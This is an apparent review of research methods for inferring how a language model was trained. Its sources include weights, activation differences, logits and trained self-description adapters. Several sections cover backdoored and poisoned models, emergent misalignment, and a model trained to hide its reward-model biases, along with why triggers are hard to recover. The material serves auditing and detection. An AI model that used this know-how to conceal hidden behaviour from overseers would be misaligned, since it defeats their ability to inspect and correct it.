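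Morris and colleagues also tested corpora that contained the true training examples, mixed with other text so that they made up between 10 and about 90 per cent of the corpus. As the share rose, the new model became more accurate and the selection moved closer to the true dataset. They conclude that someone may be able to locate leaked training data in this way. The evidence for that is suggestive at best, because a random selection would also contain more true examples as their share rose. A stronger test would count how many true examples SELECT picked and compare that with chance, especially when true examples were rare.

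The investigator doesn't need to know which optimiser the developer used. SELECT's perplexity on the 1B Llama model ranged from 1.97 to 2.73 across nine pairings of original and retraining optimisers, while random selection gave at least 3.39. SELECT worked best when the original model had been trained with plain gradient descent and worst when it had been trained with AdamW, which includes weight decay. Morris and colleagues think weight decay erases part of the signal because it shrinks the weights independently of the training examples.

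### Estimating proportions with WARP

Developers sometimes name the kinds of text they used but not the amounts, and the European Commission's template lets them withhold the exact mix. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mix from the base and finetuned weights. The investigator must already know every domain in the mix and have labelled samples of each from the same source as the training data.

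WARP also places artificial checkpoints between the two models, 15 of them in the experiments. At a checkpoint θ̃, the score of a sample x is

m = −∇ℓ(x; θ̃)·v / ‖v‖, where v = θ_f − θ̃

A sample's score is how far its update reaches in the direction of the finetuned model. When the checkpoints lie on a straight line between the two models, that direction is the same at every checkpoint, so only the gradients vary. WARP rescales the scores at each checkpoint to between 0 and 1 and averages them within each domain, giving a grid with one row per domain and one column per checkpoint. Huang and colleagues expect domains with a larger share of the training data to score higher. This expectation could fail near the finetuned end of the line, because a model that has learned a domain well has small gradients on it.

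There are two ways to turn the grid into proportions. The simpler one averages each row and applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each average divided by a temperature τ, then scales the results to sum to 1. This requires no training, but the answer depends heavily on τ, which the investigator has to choose without knowing the true mix. Row averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become shares of 37, 33 and 30 per cent if τ is 1, and 67, 24 and 9 per cent if τ is 0.1.

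The other readout is a small neural network trained to predict the mixture from the grid. To create training examples, the investigator invents a set of mixtures, finetunes a copy of the base model on each, and computes the grids. This requires dozens of finetuning runs, though they can be short. The advantage is that the network can learn which checkpoints carry the most information about each domain.

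Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 small, language models from 2018 and 2019 with little more than 100 million parameters each. They used four text datasets and treated each class within a dataset, such as a news topic or a review grade, as a domain. For each dataset, they drew 40 random mixtures of the domains, finetuned both models on 5,000 examples of each mixture, and tried to recover the proportions. They trained the network readout on 32 of the 40 finetuned models and tested it on the other eight, rotating until every model had been tested. The table shows the average error per domain. An error of 0.05 means the estimates were off by five percentage points on average. The WARP figures are for the interpolation method that performed better.

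| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess (equal shares) | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, softmax readout | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained readout | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The membership inference baseline measures how much the loss on each sample fell between the base and finetuned models, counts samples with a large fall as training members, and adds them up by domain. On BERT, it had a lower error than the softmax readout on all four datasets, which contradicts Huang and colleagues' statement that the softmax readout already outperforms all the baselines. On GPT-2, the softmax readout had the lower average error. But when they trained GPT-2 for longer on AG News, the softmax error rose to 0.183 after 12 passes over the data and 0.193 after 18, both worse than the 0.179 that a uniform guess would have scored.

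The trained readout is better, although the averages overstate its advantage. On BERT, it was much more accurate than membership inference on AG News and Yelp, but less accurate on the other two datasets. On GPT-2, it was also better on two datasets and worse on two. Its error on GPT-2 with the ten Yahoo topics was about 0.063, barely below the 0.069 of a uniform guess.

Using the real intermediate checkpoints made the estimates worse. The trained readout's error on BERT rose from 0.046 to 0.074, and the softmax readout did slightly worse than a random guess. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise in real training, which a straight-line path smooths out. Another possible reason is that the model soon learns the most common domains on the real path and their gradients shrink, so the scores no longer follow the proportions.

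The test conditions favoured the trained readout, because the models it learned from had the same data source, number of examples and training procedure as the models it was tested on. An investigator studying a released model would have to guess all three. Commercial models also go through several stages of finetuning with different objectives, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether a straight line usefully approximates the path through those stages.

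### Recovering a missing base model

SELECT and WARP both start from the base weights, which a developer may never have published. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows how to calculate them from several models that share the same base. The models must have been finetuned with LoRA, but the method works even if the adapters have been merged into the weights. Each weight matrix in the i-th merged model is W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where W is the base matrix, Mᵢ is the adapter's contribution, and only the sum is public.

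Several finetuned models can be enough to recover the base model's weights when one isn't. Suppose a base model has three weights and each finetuning run changed exactly one of them, producing the models (8, 5, 5), (5, 9, 5) and (5, 5, 1). Their average is about (6, 6.3, 3.7), which is wrong in every position. The only starting point that differs from each model in at most one weight is (5, 5, 5). With LoRA, a finetuning run may change every entry of a matrix, but the change has low rank, meaning that it affects only a few directions, so the same reasoning applies to directions instead of individual weights.

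The method, Spectral DeTuning, estimates one shared matrix W and a low-rank Mᵢ for each model that together reproduce the public weights as closely as possible. It does this without using any text or running the model. It first estimates W as the average of the finetuned matrices. It then subtracts W from each finetuned matrix and estimates Mᵢ as the strongest r directions of the difference, where r is the rank of the adapter. Next, it subtracts each Mᵢ from its finetuned matrix, averages the results to get a better estimate of W, and repeats the process. The search converges faster and more accurately if it starts with a low rank and raises it whenever progress stalls.

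Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from five adapters that users had posted online. They also recovered the weights of Mistral-7B, a language model, from 12 versions with ordinary finetuning. The typical squared error per weight was about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the finetuned versions and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the recovered base model. Eight models were enough to recover the weights from before a later stage of preference training. The recovered language models wrote text very similar to that of the originals.

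An investigator doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance. Subtracting one finetuned matrix from another cancels the base and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. Comparing all the pairs gave the correct ranks in every one of hundreds of trials. The subtraction also reveals a model with a different base, because the difference has full rank. Horwitz and colleagues found a version 1.4 Stable Diffusion model among version 1.5 models this way. An investigator could use the same check to confirm that a suspected base is the right one.

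Once W is known, subtracting it from a finetuned model's weights gives the weight difference that SELECT and WARP require. However, the method recovers only the models' most recent common ancestor. If hobbyists have made a dozen LoRA versions of a company's chat model, the method recovers the chat model, which already includes the company's own finetuning. Horwitz and colleagues also leave open the case of full finetuning, where the developer retrains all the weights and the change needn't have low rank.

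### Reading raw weights with a language model

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read a small neural network's weights, printed as text, and identify what the network had learned to do. Astra had no special training for this, unlike the adapters that researchers have trained to describe weight differences in words. To test whether Astra could identify training data, Takehi and colleagues took three small language models, trained respectively on Python code, English, and Japanese written in Latin letters, and removed the layers that connect the models' internal numbers to characters. Astra named the right language in all six attempts.

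In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the test in November with Claude Opus 5.5 and newly trained models of about 7 million weights. Claude could analyse the weights in Python but not run the models. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so it was right in five, and its stated confidence was only 0.3 to 0.4. The two studies used different networks as well as different readers, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Astra gave three different answers, all correct, so its score can't come from a fixed default answer, but the score rests on two attempts per model.

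Claude estimated that the Python model handled about 75 to 100 distinct characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two models. Source code uses far more symbols than prose, so this was a clue to the training data, but Claude argued that the pattern didn't look like code. Although it couldn't tell what kind of text had produced the weights, in the same 15 runs it always found the attention head most responsible for copying repeated sequences, which Kundu had identified by running the models.

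Kundu found similar defaults in other tests. When asked what small image generators drew, Claude answered "handwritten digits" in 11 of 21 attempts, though the generators drew circles, squares and triangles. When he padded four control programs to the same number of inputs and outputs, Claude identified them as a lunar lander game in 26 of 28 cases, because that game has that many inputs and outputs. Claude did recognise all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it wasn't inventing a task for every set of weights.

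*Can an LLM Actually Reason* points to the same weakness in image classifiers.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small networks and asked which dataset each had learned from. Claude recovered some real structure but filled the gaps with familiar templates, and in one case it mistook a network's representation of forest in satellite images for a frog. A network's shape can also suggest a dataset, rightly or wrongly, before anyone reads the weights. For example, people who know the field will think of CIFAR-10 when they see 32 by 32 inputs and ten outputs.

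*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, Alan Turing Institute, 2026) tested whether the models acting as readers use the weights at all. In 12 out of 12 cases, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the game that a small network played, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. Most of the information came from the input layer, which records where objects appear on the board. On three games that the researchers had invented, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules, and it often named a familiar game instead.

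Goworek and colleagues also tested this on language models that someone had tampered with. From the printed weights alone, Astra identified a small model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned by later finetuning in 7 of 10, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, so an investigator would have learned that something was wrong with the model but not what kind of training data to look for.

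## Inferring the subject of training from changes in activations

An investigator who can run both the finetuned model and its base model can compare their activations on the same text. With this comparison, the investigator can narrow down the subject of the finetuning further than Astra did from printed weights.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the text need not be related to the finetuning. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). One of their test models was Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, which they had finetuned on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The documents promoted false tips about baking cakes, such as preheating the oven to 450°F.

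### From activations to a guess

Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens of each sample. At each of the five positions, they averaged the activation difference over all the samples:

δ̄ = mean of (h_ft − h_base)

Here h_ft and h_base are the finetuned and base models' activations, and there is one δ̄ for each position. Averaging removes the changes that depend on the particular text. If the differences on three texts are (2.1, 0.4), (1.9, −0.5) and (2.0, 0.1), their mean is (2.0, 0). The first number rose by about 2 on every text, and the changes in the second cancelled out.

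The next step is to turn δ̄ into words. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix directly to δ̄, although δ̄ comes from the middle of the network. Patchscope uses the model's later layers instead. The investigator writes a prompt that repeats arbitrary words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends it with a question mark. At the middle layer, they replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to name whatever the vector represents.

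Patchscope's results depended on the words in the prompt and the scale of the vector. Minder and colleagues therefore used three different prompts and kept only tokens that ranked fairly high with all three. They tried 30 scales and had another language model choose the one that gave the largest set of related tokens. For the cake-baking model, the top token was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52, followed by the Korean word for "you" with 0.40. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" also appeared.

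The vector can also steer the finetuned model. Minder and colleagues added a multiple of δ̄ to the activations at every token while the model answered 20 everyday requests, using the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. When they asked the cake-baking model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. It received the top 20 tokens from each decoding method at all five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It could also send prompts to both models to test its ideas. The instructions gave no hints about the subject of the finetuning. For the cake-baking model, the agent concluded that the finetuning was for "technical culinary instruction", with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms and heating techniques.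 This guess was graded 3 out of 5. The published version doesn't include the 450°F temperature or the fact that the advice was false.

### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Another six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word. The last had learned to prefer cats.

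For comparison, other agents received normal answers to the same 20 requests but no activation data. In the table below, a query is one prompt sent to both models.

| Agent | Queries | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL results | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One organism out of 33 would be 3 per cent, so the figure of 1 per cent probably counts individual runs.)

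A grade of 2 means that the agent found the broad objective, judged generously. Under the rubric for false facts, for example, "business strategy" would be close enough for a model trained on documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes. A grade of 3 requires the exact topic and at least one key fact in general terms. A 4 requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly. A 5 requires more than three quarters in general terms and at least a quarter exactly.

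The other kinds of model had their own rubrics. For the models that gave bad advice, an agent earned a 2 by naming the field or noticing that the advice was bad. For the word game, an agent had to identify both the game and the secret word to earn the top grade. The agents without activation data did very well on the word game because the models played it openly.

The high success rate is therefore good evidence that ADL reveals the general subject of narrow finetuning. It is weaker evidence that ADL reveals the details, since the agent reached grade 4 in fewer than a third of cases even with five queries.

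ADL reveals the subject of what the model learned, which may differ from the subject of its training data. The tokens for the cat-loving model included "cat" and "kitty", although its training data consisted of number sequences. For most of the other models, steered answers did resemble the finetuning data. When Minder and colleagues converted the texts into vectors that represent their meaning, the steered answers were much closer to the finetuning data than the unsteered ones were. This comparison measures similarity in meaning, so it doesn't show that any steered answer repeats a training example.

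The grader was also a language model, GPT-5 mini, which compared each guess with the true objective and the rubric. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same guesses, the three models' agreement was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed less, at 0.65, on whether individual tokens were relevant to the finetuning, and GPT-5 mini was the most lenient. This check would miss a mistake that all three models make, but ADL's advantage was too large to depend on which of them did the grading.

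The choice of agent made little difference either. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. In a single run, GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that doesn't reason before answering, found the broad objective for 97 per cent of the organisms when given ADL results and five queries. Without the ADL results, it found the broad objective for only 12 per cent, even with 50 queries.

### Why finetuning leaves the trace

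Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every finetuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss on those documents by representing cakes whatever text it is given. This should slightly harm its performance on other text.

They tested this with an ablation, which removes part of a model's internal state to see what changes. They ran the base and finetuned models side by side on the same text and replaced the finetuned model's activation with

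h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps only an activation's component along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The finetuned model therefore continues with its own activations, except that their component along δ̄ comes from the base model. Suppose δ̄ is (2, 0), the base activation is (1, 3) and the finetuned activation is (4, 5). The result is (1, 5), because only the first coordinate lies along δ̄.

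If the overfitting explanation is right, this change should raise the loss on the finetuning documents and lower it on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues measured both losses on three small models, averaging over three sets of false facts. The loss on the finetuning documents clearly rose for all three models. The loss on ordinary text fell for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

For Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, by about as much as in a control experiment where the researchers replaced the activations along unrelated directions. The researchers think finetuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the base model's that any such replacement was disruptive. If so, the test couldn't isolate the effect of δ̄ on ordinary text, so it neither supports nor contradicts the overfitting explanation for this model. On the finetuning documents, δ̄ still had a much larger effect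 than the control directions.

An outside investigator could run only half of this test, because the other half requires the finetuning data. The trace weakened when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the finetuning data, which also fits the explanation.

### How far the trace extends

Minder and colleagues also checked token positions beyond the first five, up to the 128th, and found that later ones generally carried less information but still gave some clues to the subject. The trace became slightly stronger when the researchers retrained three of the models by adjusting all the weights instead of using adapters. In the fully finetuned Gemma model, they could even decode relevant tokens from its activations without subtracting the base model's.

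An investigator may have only an ancestor of the model to compare it with. For example, a company might privately finetune a chat model and publish the result, while the investigator has only the pretrained model from before the chat training. The activation difference then includes the effects of both stages. Minder and colleagues tested this with five sets of false facts on each of two models. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly from those it got when the comparison used the chat model. The narrow finetuning dominated the activation difference, even though the chat training was much broader.

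Chat training alone left little or nothing for ADL to find. When Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models, the steered answers showed no clear trace of it. Neither did the decoded tokens, except for seven Chinese phrases, such as "on the basis of", at one position in Qwen3 1.7B. These may reflect the chat data, but the researchers couldn't check because they had no access to it.

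Results were mixed for three image-processing models that other researchers had finetuned on biomedical pictures, food and satellite images. These datasets were more varied than the synthetic documents, and the trace almost disappeared. Even so, the agent that saw the ADL results and made no queries clearly outperformed the one that made 50 queries without them. The agent with ADL results did worse with five queries than with none. It often had the right idea at first, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary pictures to the models, which could receive only text in this test.

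### Separating the change into features

A single average vector can combine several changes. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. An autoencoder of this kind is a small network that approximates an activation a as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, called a feature; fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active; and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to make the sum accurate while keeping nearly all the fᵢ at zero. People can often interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

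OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o using a dictionary of about 2 million features. It was one of the features that became more active after the company finetuned the model on bad advice, and steering showed that such features affected the misaligned answers. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity had fallen most, several of which related to helpful assistants and supported good behaviour. These results help explain how the finetuned model misbehaves, but a weakened "helpful assistant" feature contains little information about whether the bad advice concerned medicine or cars.

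An autoencoder trained on one model may lack features that exist only in the other. Crosscoders address this by learning one dictionary for both models. A crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths z from both models' activations on the same text, then reconstructs each model's activation with its own set of directions:

base activation ≈ W_base z, finetuned activation ≈ W_ft z

Every feature therefore has two directions, one for each model. If the two are equally long, both models use the feature. If the base model's direction has a length of almost zero, the feature appears to be new.

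A feature that appears unique to a finetuned model may also exist in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), also led by Minder, examined 3,176 features that a crosscoder had classed as unique to a chat model and found that most were not. The crosscoder used an L1 penalty on the total strength of its features to keep them sparse. This penalty can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even though the base model uses the feature, an error called complete shrinkage. In the other main error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in the two models. Either error could lead an investigator to mistake something the base model had already learned for a product of the finetuning. Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch, largely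 avoided both errors.

Crosscoders can also miss the effects of narrow finetuning. They learn to reconstruct activations accurately, and a small change that matters only in some contexts contributes little to the total error, so their features mainly represent what the models share. One solution is to train an autoencoder on the activation difference alone, which *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares with a crosscoder. But subtraction works only if the activations have the same size and meaning in both models. Crosscoders don't require this, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used them to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which come from different developers.

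Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept the crosscoder but added a second term to its training loss:

‖(a_ft − a_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here a_ft and a_base are the two models' activations, and z_Δ contains only the features not reserved for what the models share. These features have to predict the activation difference, so the crosscoder can no longer leave it out. Kassem and colleagues also had both models answer the same prompts and included the answers in the crosscoder's training text, because the effects of finetuning are easier to detect in those answers.

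They tested this on ten model organisms, many of them identical or similar to those in the ADL study. For each one, they took the three features with the most uneven pair of directions. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most activated the feature matched that behaviour. The new crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The best earlier variant succeeded on six, and two others succeeded on four each, although the list of successes for one of those two adds up to five.

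In most cases, only one of the three chosen features affected the behaviour, so an investigator would have to test each candidate by steering. Kassem and colleagues also applied the method to two identical copies of a model. One copy's share of a feature's total length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference, so the method is unlikely to show a large change where there is none.

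A feature's most activating texts come from whatever text the investigator supplied, even when they look like a sample of the missing data. By default, Kassem and colleagues included the finetuning data in that text, which someone without the data couldn't do. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

They also used the same features to steer the base models of the organisms that gave bad advice, and these models gave misaligned answers too. The finetuning seems to have made an existing direction more active instead of creating a new one. If so, the pretraining text that produced the direction is also a cause of the behaviour, in the sense that the model might not have misbehaved without it. Comparing the base and finetuned models can't identify that text, since both learned from it.

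A grading model scored this crosscoder's results about the same as ADL's on false facts, bad advice and the word game. The scores are not directly comparable, because the crosscoder's grader couldn't query the models, while the ADL figures were the best published score for each task. ADL takes much less compute at the first stage, because it averages activations at 50,000 token positions, whereas the crosscoder trained on about 200 million tokens.

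### Attributing an answer to features

The features that change most during finetuning aren't necessarily the ones that cause a particular behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method developed at OpenAI to look for the causes more directly, without requiring a base model. The method attributes an answer to features inside the model rather than to training examples.

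They started with a model that OpenAI had finetuned to give inaccurate health information, which had also become misaligned in other ways. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. For every feature, they then estimated how much less probable an answer would become if the feature's activity in the prompt dropped to its usual level. Doing this exactly would require a separate run of the model for each of 2 million features, so they approximated the rise in the loss with a derivative:

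δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, a is the activation at a token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss on the answer changes with the activation. Suppose the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in the feature, and the feature is 2.5 units above its average. Then δᵢ is 0.5, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.5. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between the feature's current value and its average.

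Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δᵢ over the tokens of the prompt, then subtracted the result for the acceptable answer from the result for the misaligned one. This removes features that support both answers equally, such as those for the prompt's topic. A feature that scores 0.5 for the misaligned answer and 0.45 for the acceptable one contributes little to the misalignment.

They selected the 100 features with the largest average difference and tested them by steering. More of these features could increase or reduce misalignment than those in another set of 100, chosen by how much their activity differed between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The first set also had a larger average effect.

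The best feature increased misalignment by 53 per cent when Dupre la Tour and Mossing used it to steer an aligned model. It was also the best feature in a second study, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and increased the unwanted behaviour by 40 per cent. They called it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text.

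In ordinary web text, this feature was most active on long political arguments, but the first model had been finetuned on false health information. An investigator who assumed that the finetuning data resembled the web text would search for political writing. The feature is good evidence about how the model produces misaligned answers. But the finetuning data could strengthen a feature without resembling the text on which it is most active, and the same feature drove two different kinds of bad behaviour.

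### Comparisons from 2026

An investigator may not need activations to find the subject of finetuning. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared only the logits of the original and finetuned models, the scores from which a language model calculates its output probabilities. Their method finds the tokens whose scores rose most after finetuning on each piece of unrelated text, typically the top 100, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. A model trained on cake recipes might give "cake" a higher score everywhere, even if the word remains far too unlikely to appear in its answers.

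On the ADL benchmark for false facts, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better grades for the investigating agent, whether or not the finetuning data included unrelated text. Minder and Dumas worked on both methods, so the comparison doesn't come from a rival group.

Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens whose scores tended to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code, one group contained baking words and another coding terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the synthetic documents. The groups therefore gave clues to the format of the training data as well as its subject.

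A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them. The biases came from false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them. Diff Mining found words for colours, which fitted a bias about colours in Spanish answers, only when the text used was Spanish or multilingual.

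Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. Someone who saw only "chocolate" or "math" would know which topic to investigate, but not what the model had learned about it.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weights, activations and outputs on the same models. They finetuned Qwen3.5-4B to misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger, then measured how high each method ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. Their best method converted the main directions of the weight difference into tokens, accounting for the average effect of the model's later layers, which the logit lens ignores. A relevant word was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The same correction gave mixed results for ADL.

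Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the basic versions of these models. However, Diff Mining and ADL both depend on a trace in ordinary text, and both failed when the finetuning left none. No method worked in every case. The scores also relied on a target word that Petrowitsch and colleagues knew in advance, whereas an investigator would have to recognise the important word in a list without being told what to look for.

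For each misbehaving model, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top of its list for some of the misbehaving models, but ranked it just as high for a control. The method had correctly identified text from the training prompts, but that text caused no misbehaviour in the control.

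## Getting models to report what they were trained to do

Tokens such as "Culinary" and "Masterful" are clues, but the investigator still has to guess what the finetuning was for. A finetuned model can also write whole sentences, so an investigator could ask it what it learned. A useful answer might describe a behaviour ("I downplay fire risks"), name a topic ("basketball") or, in principle, quote a training example. The studies below scored answers for behaviours, topics and facts, so even a perfect score doesn't identify any training texts.

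### Asking the model directly

Models can describe themselves to some extent without special training, an ability that Betley and colleagues named behavioural self-awareness in 2025. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Betley's team showed that models finetuned to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behaviour, but not reliably.

Later measurements were discouraging. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, finetuned small Qwen and Gemma models to bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt began with a secret code. When asked "What topic were you trained on?", the models averaged between 1.08 and 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Putting the code in front of the question raised the averages to between 2.79 and 4.09, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge,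 because the finetuning had taught the models to bring up their topic in response to any question that followed the code.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, asked finetuned versions of Qwen3-14B whether their handling of harmful requests had become safer, riskier or neither. In one test, the models were right 12.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. They may have scored so far below chance because they favoured one answer regardless of what had changed. Larger models don't seem to do much better. Shenoy and colleagues found that correct self-reports stayed under 10 per cent in Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

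### Training an adapter to describe the change

A wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing from the model. Goel and colleagues tried to bring it out with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. An investigator who has the base model can use it without the suspect model's training data, because it learns from other models that the investigator finetunes on known data:

1. Choose thousands of topics, have a language model write sample conversations for each, and finetune a separate copy of the base model on each set.
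2. Record the correct answer for each copy, such as "the NBA" for the question "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Train a single adapter that makes every copy give its own correct answer.

The adapter A is trained to minimise

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

Here Mᵢ is one of the n finetuned copies, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer for that copy. Mᵢ ⊕ A is the copy with the adapter added, and P is the probability it gives to the whole answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, P is 0.4 and the copy contributes about 0.92 to the sum. Training changes only A. Since every copy gets the same question and adapter, the answers can differ only because of the weight differences, so the adapter has to learn to use them.

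The investigator then adds the adapter to the suspect model and asks the same question. This works only if the suspect model comes from the same base model. Each copy of Qwen3-8B took about 2.4 cents of computing time to train, so the 4,760 copies in the first test would cost about $110.

In that test, each copy had its own hidden topic and a random three-digit code that triggered it. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, they asked each test copy 20 questions and had another language model guess the topic from the answers. The table gives average scores out of 5.

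| Base model | 20 questions without the code | 20 questions with the code | Adapter, without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |

On the three larger models, the adapter did about as well without the code as the 20 questions did with it. It also found topics behind a kind of trigger absent from its training. When Goel and colleagues used an invisible character as the trigger in Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored at least 4.58, while the 20 questions scored at most 2.31. The adapter didn't need all the training copies. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 3.24 after training on 72 copies and 4.73 after 1,165.

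The training copies had rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible. The method worked just as well on test models with higher-rank adapters. On fully finetuned models, it scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

### From a topic to a summary of the data

A second test came closer to describing the training data itself. Goel and colleagues generated 8,860 news headlines and had a language model write 100 different stories for each that left out the headline. They finetuned a separate copy of the base model on each set of stories, then trained an adapter to produce the missing headline. On 100 held-out copies, the adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.98 and 2.25 for the 20 questions.

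A simpler method did nearly as well, scoring 3.65 and 4.11. Goel and colleagues asked the finetuned models for a short news story and had another model summarise it. However, they used the exact prompt from the finetuning data, which an outside investigator would have to guess.

The headline describes what 100 stories have in common, so the adapter summarised the dataset without recovering any story in it. The details were also unreliable. For the headline "A championship dragon boat race thrilled crowds during Vancouver's multicultural summer celebration", the adapter's version added a crowd of over 10,000 but still scored 5. In another case, officials had diverted library funds to road repairs, and the adapter's answer, which scored 3, was that they had delayed road repairs. An investigator could use such answers to choose search terms for a candidate corpus, but shouldn't rely on them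 for who did what.

The adapters were almost useless outside the task they had learned. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, compared with 1.00 for asking the model directly, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, compared with 1.21. An investigator would therefore have to know in advance what kind of change to look for.

Another adapter, trained to report the secret code instead of the topic, got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behaviour. A program can check a password against a scrambled version, so someone reading the program can see what it does when the password is correct without learning the password. A model's mechanism for recognising its trigger might be just as hard to reverse.

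### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to unfamiliar kinds of behaviour by using a larger base model and more varied training. They finetuned 682 versions of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories. Some versions mentioned tidal pools in any context, some introduced errors only when a user asked them to fix spelling, and others showed their quirk in only a small share of their training conversations. The correct answers were first-person descriptions, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". They also tried to remove giveaways from the training conversations, for instance by deleting explicit statements of the rule a model was following.

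The result is called an introspection adapter. Its first training stage uses the same loss as Diff Interpretation Tuning, which rewards correct descriptions but doesn't directly penalise plausible wrong ones. A second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), penalises those by comparing pairs of descriptions.

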